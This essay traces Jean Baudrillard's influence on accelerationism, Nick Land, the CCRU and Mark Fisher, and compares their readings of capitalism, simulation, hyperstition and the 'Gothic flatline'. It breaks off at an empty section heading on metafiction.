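# Jean Baudrillard's influence on accelerationism, Nick Land and Mark Fisher

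## Baudrillard's argument that a system falls when pushed to its limit

Accelerationism is the view that people should intensify capitalism, or the technology it drives, instead of resisting it. Some accelerationists hope to break through capitalism this way, and others only want to go further into it. As a critical term the word dates from the 2000s, but critics trace the idea to three French books of the 1970s, including Jean Baudrillard's *Symbolic Exchange and Death* (1976). Baudrillard (1929–2007) was a French social theorist who wrote about consumer goods, the mass media and how signs come to stand in for things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jean Baudrillard* describes him as having been, for some years, a cult figure of postmodern theory. His ideas appeared in the 1990s in the circle around the British philosopher Nick Land and the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit (CCRU),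 a collective at the University of Warwick, and later in the work of one of its members, the critic Mark Fisher. Whether that makes him a source of accelerationism depends on what he argued.

### Capitalism after May 1968

In May 1968 student protests and a general strike nearly brought down the French government. Baudrillard thought the trade unions had saved it. Left-wing theorists writing in the following years faced the problem that capitalism seemed able to make use of any opposition. Baudrillard had already made this point in 1970, at the end of *The Consumer Society*, where he wrote that modern society balances on consumption and the denunciation of consumption, as medieval society had balanced on God and the Devil. *Jean Baudrillard and the Disappearance of Resistance* (2026), an article in the *European Journal of Social Theory*, traces this suspicion through his work up to 1978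 and finds him increasingly sceptical that opposition can stay outside what it opposes.

Disappointment alone does not explain all this. In *Malign Velocities*, a critical history of accelerationism, Benjamin Noys (2014) notes that in the early 1970s the defeat of 1968 was not yet evident, and many people were still trying to radicalise the struggles it had begun. The economy was also slowing down. The three books he groups together came out around the time of the oil crisis and the end of the gold standard, so their talk of capitalism's limitless powers was at odds with events.

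The earliest of the three is *Anti-Oedipus* (1972), by the philosopher Gilles Deleuze and the psychoanalyst Félix Guattari. They argued that, unlike any earlier society, capitalism loosens people, goods and desires from their fixed places, roles and rules (they called this deterritorialization) and then ties them down again in the family and the market. The economist Samir Amin advised poor countries to withdraw from the world market. Deleuze and Guattari thought this resembled fascist economics and suggested that revolutionaries do the opposite: go further in the market's own direction and "accelerate the process", a phrase they credited to Nietzsche. They phrased this as a series of questions, with a "perhaps" in the middle, but they fairly clearly meant that the ties had to loosen until capitalism could no longer retie them.

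Jean-François Lyotard replied in *Libidinal Economy* (1974) that this did not go far enough. Deleuze and Guattari still pictured desire as a force outside capitalism, which capitalism fed on and rebels could therefore appeal to. Lyotard held that nothing was outside capitalism in this way, and that the only desire available was capitalism's own. He notoriously concluded that the English poor who went into the mines and foundries had enjoyed the destruction of their own bodies there. He lost most of his friends on the left over the passage, and later called *Libidinal Economy* his "evil book".

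### How production gave way to the code

Baudrillard cites both works in a note to the preface of *Symbolic Exchange and Death*, and his disagreement with them rests on a claim about economics. He starts from the linguist Ferdinand de Saussure's comparison of words to coins. A coin has one kind of value because its owner can exchange it for a real good, and another because it stands in a definite relation to all the other coins in the system. Marx similarly distinguishes use-value, what a thing is good for, from exchange-value, what it trades for on the market. Baudrillard thinks the two kinds of value have separated. In what he calls simulation, signs are exchanged for one another, and can be because they are no longer exchanged for anything real.

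Baudrillard's plainest example is money. Once currencies float against each other and no longer convert into gold, money stops representing a stock of wealth and becomes pure circulation. He says labour has changed in the same way. A job used to produce something society wanted, but now it mainly shows that its holder has a place in society, and whether the work produces anything hardly matters. He sees flexitime, retraining and the made-to-measure job as ways of finding everyone a position. He calls the models and signs that generate goods, needs and opinions in advance "the code", and says they govern such a society.

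He fits this into a longer history of simulacra, meaning copies or models. Mike and Nicholas Gane's introduction to the 2017 edition lays out the sequence. From the Renaissance through the baroque the typical simulacrum was the counterfeit: masks, theatre, painted illusions. In the industrial age it was the product of the factory. In the present, third order the model comes before the thing that seems to copy it, often in paired form: two political parties that alternate, two firms that share a market. Baudrillard asked why the World Trade Center had two towers, and his answer was that a duopoly is the most stable form a monopoly can take. Hyperreality is the condition that results. Reality comes out of models, and nobody can tell original and copy apart any longer. (Fisher would build on this part of the theory.)

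Baudrillard argues that each order keeps the previous one going as a decoy, so revolutionaries keep attacking the order that has just passed. Their energy goes back into the system, he writes, as if round a Moebius strip. Capital no longer depends on production, but it still needs people to believe in production, and Marxists help by treating it as the real site of struggle. He read the oil crisis the same way, arguing that scarcity returned just as work was losing its meaning and gave production a seriousness it no longer had by itself.

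### Work as a gift

If force and opposition only feed the system, something of a different kind would have to stop it. Baudrillard found a candidate in the work of the anthropologist Marcel Mauss, who had studied societies where a gift obliges its receiver to give something back. Baudrillard calls this symbolic exchange, as opposed to exchange measured by value. Whoever gives something the other side cannot repay has power over them until they answer with a gift the giver cannot match. He uses the term "reversibility" to mean that power can be overturned in this way.

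Baudrillard applies this to wages. On the Marxist account, a worker sells labour power, the employer pays less than the labour yields and keeps the difference, and a strike wins some of it back. Baudrillard reverses the roles. He thinks the German words for employer and employee, *Arbeitgeber* (giver of work) and *Arbeitnehmer* (taker of work), are accurate, because capital gives the job and the worker is in its debt. The wage seems to settle the account, but it prevents the worker from giving anything back, since the employer promptly pays for whatever the worker puts into the job. The worker then has to spend the money, and so becomes a taker again, this time of consumer goods. Television messages that allow no reply and the welfare state's offer of security have the same structure. Anyone who thinks of power as taking will try to take things back, which leaves the gift unchallenged.

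Baudrillard considers whether workers could overload the arrangement. If wages no longer measure labour, there is no right price for a day's work and no reason to stop at a reasonable demand. The slogan becomes "maximum wage for minimum labour", and he imagines workers asking for rises of 50, 100 or 200 per cent. If the system pays people for being present, they can demand that it pay them without limit. He thinks this might send the system "into orbit", but he concedes that capital can respond with relative ease because it has money, and that unions will steer the demand back into negotiation.

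So Baudrillard looks for a gift the system does not have, and arrives at death. He reasons from the history of slavery. When a victor spares a prisoner of war, the prisoner owes him his life. The slave, and after him the labourer, gives that life back little by little, through years of work that Baudrillard calls slow death. This never clears the debt, because the master can always grant more life in return. Only a life handed back all at once would match what the master gave.

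Baudrillard's modern example is hostage-taking. When the captors want a ransom, he says, the affair is ordinary bargaining. This changes when their demands make a bargain impossible, as he thought had happened during ten days of talks at The Hague. The captors are then offering their own deaths. The strongest thing the state can do is kill them, which only gives them what they had already offered, and it has nothing greater to offer in return. He concludes that the system can respond only with its own collapse. He briefly dismisses the hostages' innocence as irrelevant on the symbolic plane.

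This argument is the weakest part of the book. In a note to the preface, Baudrillard defines death as a form in which fixed identities and values dissolve, not the real death of a body. Yet his examples work only if the slave and the hostage-taker die, or are at least ready to. The argument also requires states to be bound by the rule of the gift. Baudrillard claims that nothing, "not even the system", escapes the symbolic obligation, but he does not show why a government that shoots the captors and carries on has lost anything. His evidence is the disarray of the authorities in such moments and the sudden collapse of power in 1968, though by his own account the unions then rescued that power.

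### The source of the "hyperlogic" sentence

Another argument in the preface, the one that sounds accelerationist, does not depend on gifts. Baudrillard says that a system that works perfectly comes close to the tautology "A is A". At that point it is both absolutely powerful and absurd, and a gentle push will topple it. Since systems become more fragile as they become more coherent, he calls for a catastrophic strategy rather than a dialectical one. Things must go "to the limit, where quite naturally they collapse and are inverted". The Ganes treat this as a separate option from symbolic disruption, though the two can be combined. Baudrillard himself does not separate them, since he thinks reversibility begins at the limit.

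Baudrillard puts the idea most crisply in a 1978 essay, *In the Shadow of the Silent Majorities*, where he writes that "a system is abolished only by pushing it into hyperlogic". The line is easy to misattribute to his 1976 book, whose preface contains the phrase "a hyperlogic of death and destruction". It appears in a part of the essay headed "From Resistance to Hyperconformity", and this context changes its meaning a good deal.

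The essay is about the masses, whom politicians and pollsters invoke but who mostly do not answer. Baudrillard plays on two meanings of the French *faire masse*, to form a mass and to form an electrical earth. He argues that the masses absorb every message and drain away its force, as an earth drains away charge. His example is the night in 1977 when France extradited the German lawyer Klaus Croissant. A few hundred people demonstrated outside the prison while twenty million watched France play a World Cup qualifier. Commentators blamed manipulation. Baudrillard thought this insulted the twenty million, because he saw their indifference as their own doing and a kind of retaliation.

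Baudrillard contrasts the mass with older forms of resistance, which opposed the system directly. People refused vaccination or schooling, or close-knit groups reinterpreted official messages in their own terms. The mass instead accepts everything and overdoes it, which he calls hyperconformity. Told to consume, people consume more and more, for "any useless and absurd purpose", until consumption has lost all connection with need and economists can no longer make sense of it. Told to look after their health, they demand so much treatment that doctors no longer know what they are for and social security risks collapse. He had sketched this idea a year earlier in an essay on the Centre Pompidou, the new arts centre in Paris. *Jean Baudrillard and the Disappearance of Resistance* recounts that he urged the public to flock to the building until it gave way under their weight.

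In Baudrillard's argument, the system implodes rather than bursting outward through a barrier. It collapses as its distinctions, such as those between sick and well or need and whim, lose all meaning.

In context, the sentence about hyperlogic is less an instruction than a description of what the masses know, which is that there is no liberation and that a system ends only when it is pushed into hyperlogic. They did not wait for a theory, and they follow no plan. Baudrillard warns his readers against making the masses into a new revolutionary hero, and he mocks intellectuals who find rebellion in everyday banality. He had also changed his mind, or at least his emphasis. In 1976 he had dismissed consumption as an answer to the gift of work, because it only tightened the spiral of domination. Two years later, he argued that excessive consumption would wreck the economy.

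### Whether this is accelerationism

Baudrillard did not call himself an accelerationist. Noys applied the label to him some thirty years later, as a criticism. Noys had come across the work of Land and the CCRU in the early 1990s, while writing a thesis on Georges Bataille, and at first called it "Deleuzian Thatcherism". When these ideas revived in the 2000s, he wanted a more exact term and settled on "accelerationism". He later realised that the word already occurs in *Lord of Light*, a 1967 science-fiction novel by Roger Zelazny that he had read and forgotten. He traced the first theories of the strategy to *Anti-Oedipus*, *Libidinal Economy* and *Symbolic Exchange and Death*, each of which, he says, tried to outdo the one before. He links each book to an aspect of capitalism, with Deleuze and Guattari's tied to production, Lyotard's to credit and Baudrillard's to inflation, in which money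 and signs multiply while losing their value.

The dispute among these writers is documented, but their shared label came from a later critic, Noys, and he hesitates to apply it to the third of them, Baudrillard. He writes that Baudrillard "takes a distance from accelerationism" because he rejects the faith in production that Marxists shared with Deleuze and Guattari. Baudrillard had already attacked the left's "unbridled romanticism of productivity" in *The Mirror of Production* (1973). In his account, a negative force speeds up, floods back into the system and makes it implode, which Noys calls "terminal accelerationism".

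Noys is right to hesitate, and the book contains better evidence than he cites. In its first chapter, Baudrillard discusses the long post-war boom, with its rockets, Concorde and new industrial estates, and tells readers not to interpret this growth as an acceleration. He sees it as a swelling of the signs of production after production itself has lost its purpose. Accelerating through capitalism requires a force inside it that is worth speeding up, and for Baudrillard that force has gone. He shares the other two books' strategy of following the system's logic further than the system does, but not their view of where this leads. Deleuze and Guattari hoped for a breakthrough, while he expected a collapse with nothing promised afterwards.

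Baudrillard himself accuses his rivals of nostalgia, because they looked to desire as something capitalism had repressed and a revolution could set free. He argues that the present system already sets things free constantly. It floats currencies and uproots workers, and the energies it releases all return to it. Since society can be described equally well in Deleuze's terms or as a money market, he thinks it is impossible to tell a revolutionary flow from a capitalist one. In his view, the system can bind or unbind energies, like God, and the only thing it cannot survive is reversal. He agrees with Lyotard that workers find a dark enjoyment in their own abjection, but denies that enjoying powerlessness ever abolished power.

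Lyotard had already responded to earlier versions of the theory in 1974, arguing that capitalist exchange has as much libidinal intensity as the "alleged" symbolic kind. He saw Baudrillard's gift-giving societies as a fantasy of the "good hippy", one more innocent place outside capital. The objection has force, because Baudrillard accuses the others of clinging to an exit and then names one himself. His best defence is that symbolic exchange is a rule, not a place or a people, and that it still haunts modern institutions because they block it. This answers the charge that he idealises gift-giving societies, but it doesn't prove that the rule has any hold over states and markets.

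Noys observes that all three books end up so immersed in capitalism that a radical strategy looks like capital's own. His main objection follows from this: if the way out is to do more of what the system does, the most likely result is more of the system. This objection seems fatal to hyperconformity, and Baudrillard anticipated it.

 

In the 1978 essay, Baudrillard admits that the system benefits from runaway consumption and even encourages it. He says this "isn't the main thing", and predicts that over the long run the excess will detach the economy from any rational purpose and destroy it. He doesn't say when. People in rich countries now consume far more medicine than they did in 1978, and the cost strains health budgets, but medicine survives as an institution. *Jean Baudrillard and the Disappearance of Resistance* concludes that mass indifference can work equally as a refusal of power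 or as a condition of present-day domination. Baudrillard offers no way to tell which is happening, and he wrote that "no one can measure the strength" of the masses' challenge to the system.

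## What Nick Land and the CCRU took from Baudrillard and what they refused

Nick Land taught philosophy at the University of Warwick until 1998, when he resigned and left academia. From 1995 he and the cultural theorist Sadie Plant were at the centre of the CCRU, which mixed French philosophy with cybernetics, science fiction, rave music and the occult. David Stubbs, in *Remembering Mark Fisher* (2017), describes its work as a reproach to a complacent older generation of left-leaning philosophers. Plant left after a couple of years and Land took over. The group often published under its collective name, and its anonymously edited *Writings 1997–2003* says that nobody is in a position "to accept attribution" for the work, so it is often hard to tell which member had read what.

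Land cites Baudrillard very little, and citation would be the strongest evidence that Baudrillard influenced him and the CCRU. Members may also have worked alongside people who translated Baudrillard or wrote about him. The weakest evidence is a likeness between their ideas, which later readers may have noticed and which could exist without any direct link if both drew on the same older writers.

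### Land's citations

*Fanged Noumena* (2011), edited by Robin Mackay and Ray Brassier, consists mostly of Land's essays from 1987 to 2007. Its index of names lists Baudrillard once. It lists eleven pages for Jacques Derrida, whose deconstruction Land liked to mock, and eighteen for Georges Bataille, while Deleuze and Guattari appear throughout. The collection leaves out Land's 1992 book on Bataille, so the index is not a complete record of his reading, but it does cover the 1990s essays that made his name.

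The single mention comes in "Cyberrevolution" (1995), a story in the form of a television debate. A presenter asks three experts about a wave of sabotage by a leaderless network. A French professor explains that the saboteurs have taken Deleuze and Guattari's books as a programme, which the philosophers never intended. An American who runs an imaginary research group on "telecommunications diseases" dismisses this, calling Deleuze and Guattari irresponsible kooks whose predictions are now coming true. He adds that Derrida and Baudrillard were basket-cases too, "but at least they were domesticated".

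The American is a comic character, so his insult is not simply Land's opinion. But the joke depends on ranking Deleuze and Guattari above Baudrillard, on the grounds that people could use their work while universities could safely teach his. The rest of Land's work supports this ranking.

Land later gave his own history of the movement in *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* (2017). He quotes the "accelerate the process" passage from *Anti-Oedipus* at length and adds an 1848 speech in which Marx supported free trade because it would hasten the social revolution. He credits Noys with the name but does not mention Baudrillard, whom Noys counts as one of the movement's three founders.

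This omission is weaker evidence than it looks, because Lyotard, whom Land had quoted at length in 1993, is missing as well. A short polemic can leave out a real influence. The near-absence of Baudrillard from Land's 1990s essays is stronger evidence, since Land was then writing for academic journals and footnoting his sources. But it is evidence only about Land, as Fisher discussed Baudrillard at length in his doctoral thesis at Warwick.

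### Plant and Grant

Plant had published on Baudrillard before the CCRU existed. Her first book, *The Most Radical Gesture* (1992), is about the Situationists, a group around Guy Debord that was active in France before and after 1968. They argued that modern life had become a "spectacle", a stream of images that people watch instead of living. Plant held that this idea anticipated Baudrillard's hyperreality and that postmodern theory as a whole was built on Situationist ideas. But she considered the two radically opposed, because the Situationists wanted to overthrow the world of appearances they described, while the postmodernists celebrated it.

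Plant returned to Baudrillard in *Baudrillard's woman* (1993), a chapter on his book *Seduction* (1979) in the Routledge essay collection *Forget Baudrillard?*. *Seduction* argued that feminists who demand power and a sexuality of their own accept masculine terms, and that femininity already has its own power in the play of appearances. Plant was among the feminist critics who took this as a provocation.

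Vincent Lê, in *The Most Radical Philosopher* (2022), argues that Sadie Plant's early work looked for a form of criticism that the powers it attacked could never absorb. He argues that she later turned to technology because she found increasingly autonomous machines opening up a space outside the human spectacle. Her early search starts from the problem Baudrillard posed in 1976, but he would not have accepted machines as the answer. She need not have got the problem from him, since the Situationists had their own word for it, "recuperation", and Baudrillard himself was writing in their wake.

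The other link is Iain Hamilton Grant, a philosopher who studied at Warwick. Wikipedia's *Iain Hamilton Grant* lists Land among his influences, which places him in this milieu. Urbanomic's *Iain Hamilton Grant* records that he translated both Lyotard's *Libidinal Economy* and Baudrillard's *Symbolic Exchange and Death*. Both translations came out in 1993. Land's essay "Machinic Desire", from the same year, quotes Lyotard in Grant's translation. Grant's role shows that *Symbolic Exchange and Death* was also easily available at Warwick, but there is no similar trace of Land using it.

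### Bataille as a common source

Some of what Land and Baudrillard share probably goes back to Georges Bataille (1897–1962), a French writer on economics, eroticism and religion. Bataille took from Mauss the case of chiefs who give away or destroy their wealth to humiliate a rival, and built a general theory on it. He argued that the sun supplies more energy than living things can use, so every society produces a surplus that it cannot invest and has to waste on festivals, monuments, sacrifices or wars. In his view, economists go wrong because they start from scarcity.

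Land's one academic book, *The Thirst for Annihilation* (1992), is about Bataille, and the essays in *Fanged Noumena* often return to Bataille's solar economy. Baudrillard devotes a section of *Symbolic Exchange and Death* to Bataille. This shared interest alone could explain why Land and Baudrillard both write about excess and death where other critics of capitalism write about exploitation.

Baudrillard and Land took different things from Bataille. In a 1976 review, Baudrillard objected that Bataille had misread Mauss, because there is no gift without a return, and so the sun, which gives without receiving, is a poor model. Baudrillard was interested in the obligation to give back. Land kept the sun as a model and was drawn to expenditure that involves no obligation and has no human purpose. In his writing of the 1990s, capitalism takes over this role.

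### Capitalism as a runaway circuit

Land sets out his mechanism most fully in "Machinic Desire". It starts from the distinction between negative and positive feedback in cybernetics, the study of control and feedback. A thermostat uses negative feedback, turning the heating down when the room gets too warm so that the temperature stays near a set point. In positive feedback, the output of a process strengthens its own cause, so the output keeps growing. Land equates negative feedback with the tying-down that Deleuze and Guattari saw in the family and the state, and positive feedback with deterritorialization. He criticises a passage he quotes from Lyotard's *Libidinal Economy* for treating all feedback as stabilising.

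Land then treats human beings as thermostats, drawing on Freud's description of the nervous system as an apparatus for getting rid of stimulation or keeping it as low as possible. He compares Freud's organism to a small walled city, and he groups self, family and state as a "human security system" that admits outside forces only on its own terms. Freud had also noticed compulsions that did not aim at calm. Land thinks these were positive feedback, which Freud could only understand as a wound or a shock.

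Land finds positive feedback at its strongest in markets. He says "greed" is the wrong word for what drives a capitalist trying to double ten billion dollars, because it makes the drive personal, when such a person is really a component in a control circuit. In 2017 he described the circuit as commerce and industry exciting each other. Sales pay for machines, and the machines make more goods to sell. The market also offers a replacement for whatever people used to settle through custom, charity or politics, so less and less remains outside it that could slow it down.

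The circuit also becomes more intelligent as computers and prices take over decisions people used to make. Land concludes that the history of capitalism is "an invasion from the future by an artificial intelligent space", which has to assemble itself from the resources of the humans it will displace. He supports this with a theory about the origin of life from the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith, who suggested that clay crystals copied themselves before there were genes and built up parts of DNA, which then replaced them. Land enthusiastically takes up the roboticist Hans Moravec's idea that a similar handover from people to machines was now under way.

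The phrase about the future can be read as a claim about investment rather than time travel. Land notes that money can stand in for an unknown quantity, so a future nobody has seen enters present calculations as a number. If investors pay today for what a technology may become, their expectations help to produce the steps that lead to it. Land goes further and treats the end state as already guiding the process, but it is hard to say what evidence would count against this claim.

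"Meltdown", which Land presented at Warwick's Virtual Futures conference in May 1994, retells all this as world history. In his account, Renaissance trade and ocean navigation set off the runaway process, markets learn to manufacture intelligence, and governments try and fail to take control. Matthew d'Ancona opens *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI* with the essay's line "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future".

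Land argues that the market is dissolving the structures that hold people in place, so a revolutionary should want more of it. "Machinic Desire" calls for "ever more uninhibited marketization". In his view, socialists have only ever criticised an early stage of capitalism.

Land offers little beyond analogy to show why this runaway process should continue until people have permanently lost control. Runaway processes usually stop when they use up their fuel or meet a limit, as fires and epidemics do. Mackay and Brassier mention that in his writings the circuit reaches infinite density in 2012. It is unclear how seriously he meant the date, since much of this work is theory-fiction, which treats theory and fiction as one genre.

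### Where Land and Baudrillard part

These essays have much in common with *Symbolic Exchange and Death*. Land agrees with Baudrillard that criticism from outside cannot hurt capitalism. In "Machinic Desire", he steers towards a "catastrophe threshold" and refuses to commit to any new society, much as Baudrillard had called for a catastrophic strategy with nothing promised afterwards. In 2017 Land held that destroying capitalism and intensifying it are the same thing, which is close to Baudrillard's sentence about hyperlogic. But Land had sources for most of this in *Anti-Oedipus* and *Libidinal Economy*, both of which he cites, and his debt to them is enough to explain the likeness without Baudrillard's influence.

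Land and Baudrillard also disagree about what is speeding up. For Land it is production, in the very wide sense that Deleuze and Guattari gave the word, and he writes that "nothing is given, everything is produced". He was arguing with Kant there and probably not thinking of Baudrillard, but the line directly contradicts *Symbolic Exchange and Death*, in which Baudrillard argues that production has lost its purpose and that power rests on giving.

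Baudrillard and Land both attach importance to money no longer being tied to metal, but they draw opposite conclusions from it. Baudrillard took floating currencies as proof that signs no longer referred to anything real. Land sees the move from metal to credit as a step in capital's development, because credit lets an economy act on things that do not exist yet. Land's reading fits the financing of new technology better, while Baudrillard's better explains why so much financial activity never leads to anything outside finance.

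For Baudrillard, the system ends in a reversal, when its own power turns against it. Land describes no such reversal. In his account, the circuit crosses a threshold and continues without its human hosts, so the outcome is a disaster only from their point of view. In Baudrillard's hostage example, death needs someone to offer it and someone to receive it. Land's "artificial death" is an impersonal state that matter and machines are heading towards, without anyone offering it to anyone else.

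Land and Baudrillard differ most on whether anything human survives. Baudrillard expected no liberated humanity, but symbolic exchange is still a relation between people. Land had once had human beneficiaries in mind too. In his late-1980s essay on Kant and capital, he looked to women to break up the patriarchal nation state, and Verso's *On Nick Land* quotes a passage from it on "a radical international socialism". By 1993 this was gone from his work, and "Machinic Desire" dismisses any appeal to community, tribe, custom or authenticity as nostalgia for the world before capitalism. Had Land discussed symbolic exchange, he would presumably have dismissed it as nostalgia too. Lyotard had already made much the same complaint.

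Land may be replying to Baudrillard in a late passage of the 2017 essay, where he links an "implosion" of society's ability to make decisions to the "explosion" of modernity. Baudrillard had set implosion against explosion, but Land insists that the two work together, as in a hydrogen bomb, where one blast crushes the fuel for the next. However, the media theorist Marshall McLuhan had made the same pair of words common in the 1960s, and Land names neither him nor Baudrillard.

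### Hyperstition and hyperreality

The CCRU's best-known coinage, hyperstition, sounds as though it came from Baudrillard. It means a fiction or idea that helps to make itself real. Land described the process in his 1995 essay "Hypervirus", using hype as his example. A company sells a product on what it is going to be, and other people act on that prospect, which makes it arrive sooner. Land also writes that the question to ask of culture is now how it spreads rather than what it means.

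The fullest account of the idea is the CCRU's *Lemurian Time War*, published in a 2004 book of essays on the novelist William Burroughs. An informant calling himself William Kaye tells the group that in 1958, in a private library in New York, Burroughs found an old copy of a story he would not write until 1987. A secret organisation called the Board works to control such disorders of time. The CCRU reports all this with footnotes and page references to Burroughs's real books, and repeatedly doubts its own witness. This form suits the subject because a fiction that looks like research is more likely to have effects.

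Kaye draws the contrast with postmodernism. He says postmodernists think the distinction between real and unreal has no substance or does not matter. People who practise hyperstition need the distinction because they want to move something from one side to the other, so they attend to "degrees of realization". He accuses critics of disarming Burroughs by treating him as an experimental stylist. He also warns against confusing Burroughs's motto "nothing is true" with a postmodern "nothing is real". On his reading, the motto means that many realities compete and none is the authorised version.

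*Lemurian Time War* never mentions Baudrillard. It attacks the theory that texts refer only to other texts, which sounds more like a popular version of Derrida. The group had attacked postmodern culture before. Mark Fisher and Robin Mackay's *Pomophobia* (1997) opens at a London art event where film of Stalin's funeral, a Donna Summer record and readings from the philosopher Theodor Adorno play at once to listless visitors. In the conclusion, which Xenogothic's *Hegemony of the Cliché* (2020) quotes, Fisher and Mackay complain of the "dreary textocratic dribblings of post-theory".

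Kaye's contrast would be only partly right as a criticism of Baudrillard. Baudrillard does say that nobody can tell original and copy apart any longer, which is incompatible with a theory that grades things by how real they have become. But he never held that models have no effects. In his third order of simulacra, the model comes first and produces reality, which is also how a hyperstition works. Kaye also describes control as limiting in advance what people can experience, much as Baudrillard's code produces needs and opinions in advance, though the CCRU credits this idea to Burroughs.

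The models of hyperreality keep producing variations on themselves and hold the system steady, whereas a hyperstition is supposed to let in something new. People can also launch a hyperstition deliberately, as a weapon against the dominant version of reality. Baudrillard left almost no room for that kind of action, and the masses he described in 1978 follow no plan.

The CCRU's optimism on this point lacks support. *Lemurian Time War* asks readers to track degrees of realization but offers no way to measure them. Many heavily promoted products fail, and most fictions never come true. Listing the ones that did, which is only possible afterwards, does not show that the fictions caused the events they described.

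## Mark Fisher's use of hyperreality

Land barely mentions Baudrillard, but Mark Fisher, Land's younger colleague in the CCRU, gave Baudrillard a central place in his doctoral thesis, *Flatline Constructs* (Fisher, 1999). Fisher abbreviates eighteen titles he cites often. Four are by Baudrillard, more than by any other author, including *Symbolic Exchange and Death* in Grant's translation. Fisher submitted the thesis at Warwick in July 1999, and Zero Books reissued it in 2025.

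### The Gothic flatline

The thesis opens with two passages about things that seem alive. In Gustav Meyrink's novel *The Golem*, a man watches scraps of paper chase each other round a square, driven by a wind he can't feel, and wonders whether some unseen wind moves people too. In *Life on the Screen* (1995), the psychologist Sherry Turkle describes children who accept that a computer can think and have a personality, though they know it isn't alive. Fisher asks whether human beings might be as "dead" as such machines, instead of the usual question of whether the machines might be alive.

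Fisher admits that the question is badly put, because it is unclear what it would mean for everything to be dead. He instead asks what can act, whether or not it is alive. His term "Gothic flatline" means a plane on which nobody can tell the animate from the inanimate. He took "flatline" from William Gibson's *Neuromancer* (1984), in which hackers "flatline" when their brain activity stops and a dead hacker survives as a recorded personality. Fisher calls his approach Gothic Materialism because it keeps the zombies and demons of horror fiction but drops the supernatural.

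Fisher's best example comes from Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics. Wartime airmen half-seriously blamed gremlins for trouble in flight. Wiener's explanation was that engineers shape a plane's wings to keep it steady, so a pilot who forces it into an unusual manoeuvre feels it resist, as a hostile person would. This explains why people credit machines with a will, but Fisher needs more than that. Wiener also thought that people sense a will in each other in the same way, by meeting something that maintains itself and helps or hinders them. If he was right, the airmen's mistake is harder to distinguish from how people ordinarily perceive each other.

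Fisher contrasts Baudrillard with Deleuze and Guattari, who describe the blurring of living and nonliving in an opposite mood. He places Baudrillard at the end of a line of social critics who used lifelessness as an accusation, as Marx did with "dead labour". In Baudrillard's version, the inanimate has taken over and nothing new can happen. For Deleuze and Guattari, matter that isn't biologically alive is still full of activity. Fisher mostly sides with them, and says in his introduction that he wants to get beyond Baudrillard's "terminal melancholy".

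### What Fisher took from Baudrillard

Fisher accepts Baudrillard's three orders of simulacra and proposes Norbert Wiener as a source for them. In *Cybernetics* (1948), Wiener wrote that people in every age have built imitations of life from the technology they had. They made clockwork figures for music boxes in Newton's time, heat engines in the nineteenth century and, in Wiener's day, machines that opened doors by photocell or aimed guns by radar. Baudrillard similarly distinguishes the automaton, a courtly toy that resembles a person, from the factory robot, which only has to do a person's work, and both from present-day information systems. Fisher says this scheme "could almost be a gloss on Wiener" and calls Wiener a powerful but uncredited influence.

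Fisher's evidence is mainly the likeness, together with Baudrillard's interest in cybernetics, which dates from his first book in 1968. Baudrillard names Marshall McLuhan and the biologist Jacques Monod as sources instead, and his first order includes masks and theatre, which have little to do with machines. Still, if Fisher is even partly right, Baudrillard and Land were both working with the theory of feedback. Land was interested in runaway feedback, while Baudrillard wrote about feedback that keeps a system in place through constant requests for people's responses.

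Baudrillard's example of the opinion poll made a lasting impression on Fisher. A poll is supposed to report what voters think, but voters who read it may change their minds, and nobody can find out afterwards what they would have thought without it. Baudrillard concludes that the question of whether polls affect votes is undecidable, and that the poll has replaced the public opinion it was meant to measure. Fisher adds a case from the sociologist William Bogard. Police and advertisers draw up profiles to pick out suspects or customers, and over time the people they target come to resemble the profile. Nobody can then say whether the profile predicted the behaviour or encouraged it.

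Fisher also adopts Baudrillard's claim that cybernetic simulation ends theory and fiction as separate genres. Science fiction used to depend on a separation between the real world and an imagined one, and social theory on a separation between society and the theory describing it. A model that produces what it describes removes both separations. Fisher therefore reads novels and films as works of theory, and he points out that "cyberspace" began as a word in Gibson's fiction and became part of ordinary life.

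The philosopher Douglas Kellner complained that Baudrillard's books were good science fiction but problematic as social theory. Fisher replies that this assumes the division between fiction and theory that Baudrillard disputes. His reply is fair up to a point, but a theory can be wrong about the world in a way that a novel can't. If nothing separates the two, it is hard to say what would count against Fisher's own account.

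The English novelist J. G. Ballard matters to both Baudrillard and Fisher because his fiction of the late 1960s and 1970s already treats advertising, television and car crashes as a single landscape. One section of *The Atrocity Exhibition* (1969) imitates a scientific report on people's sexual responses to Ronald Reagan. Pranksters handed it out at the 1980 Republican convention with its obscene title removed and the party's seal added. Ballard heard that delegates took it for a real position paper on the candidate's subliminal appeal. The text caused no scandal, and Fisher can't decide whether the prank was the perfect act of subversion or proof that subversion had become impossible. The story is second-hand, which makes it weak evidence, but it illustrates well the problem Baudrillard had posed in the 1970s.

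### What Fisher rejected

Baudrillard admired Ballard's *Crash* for refusing to judge its characters, who find car accidents erotic. Fisher agrees with him on this but interprets the crashes differently. According to Fisher, Baudrillard sees them as the point where a perfectly rational system turns into symbolic exchange, a view Fisher considers nostalgic for primitive ritual.

Baudrillard argues in *Symbolic Exchange and Death* that a system falls by becoming too perfect. This reversal at the limit is the part of his work that later readers connected with accelerationism. Fisher returns to it in his last chapter, where he describes Baudrillard's history as ending in a code "that can only be subverted by its own drive to perfectibility". He does not build on the argument, and turns straight to Gibson and to Deleuze and Guattari for other possibilities.

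Fisher mainly disagrees with Baudrillard's picture of a closed loop of perfect copies. In his later essays, Baudrillard treats cloning as the final stage of mass production. Factories made identical objects, and cloning would make identical beings, designed from the outset to be copied. Sexual reproduction introduces difference by mixing two parents, and Baudrillard thinks that without it there is only "the Hell of the same".

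Fisher answers with Deleuze and Guattari's idea of contagion. Vampires spread by infecting others rather than by having children, and infection joins unlike things. Abandoning sexual reproduction therefore need not mean more of the same. Biology supports him on this, since bacteria reproduce without sex and still vary, through copying errors and by passing genes to one another. Fisher also finds some support in Baudrillard, who wrote of "the simulacrum's revenge". Once machines no longer had to look like people, they could multiply without limit, and the human workforce multiplied with them, as in the sorcerer's apprentice.

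Fisher does keep one piece of symbolic exchange in his thesis. Baudrillard argued that in what he called primitive societies, a person's shadow or double was a real partner, friendly or hostile, that the person could bargain with, and that modern psychology turned this partner into a lost part of the self. Fisher connects the idea with the hackers in Gibson's later novels, who "make deals with things" they meet in cyberspace. Baudrillard thought this kind of exchange had disappeared, but Fisher suggests that computers are bringing it back.

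### Metafiction and hyperfiction

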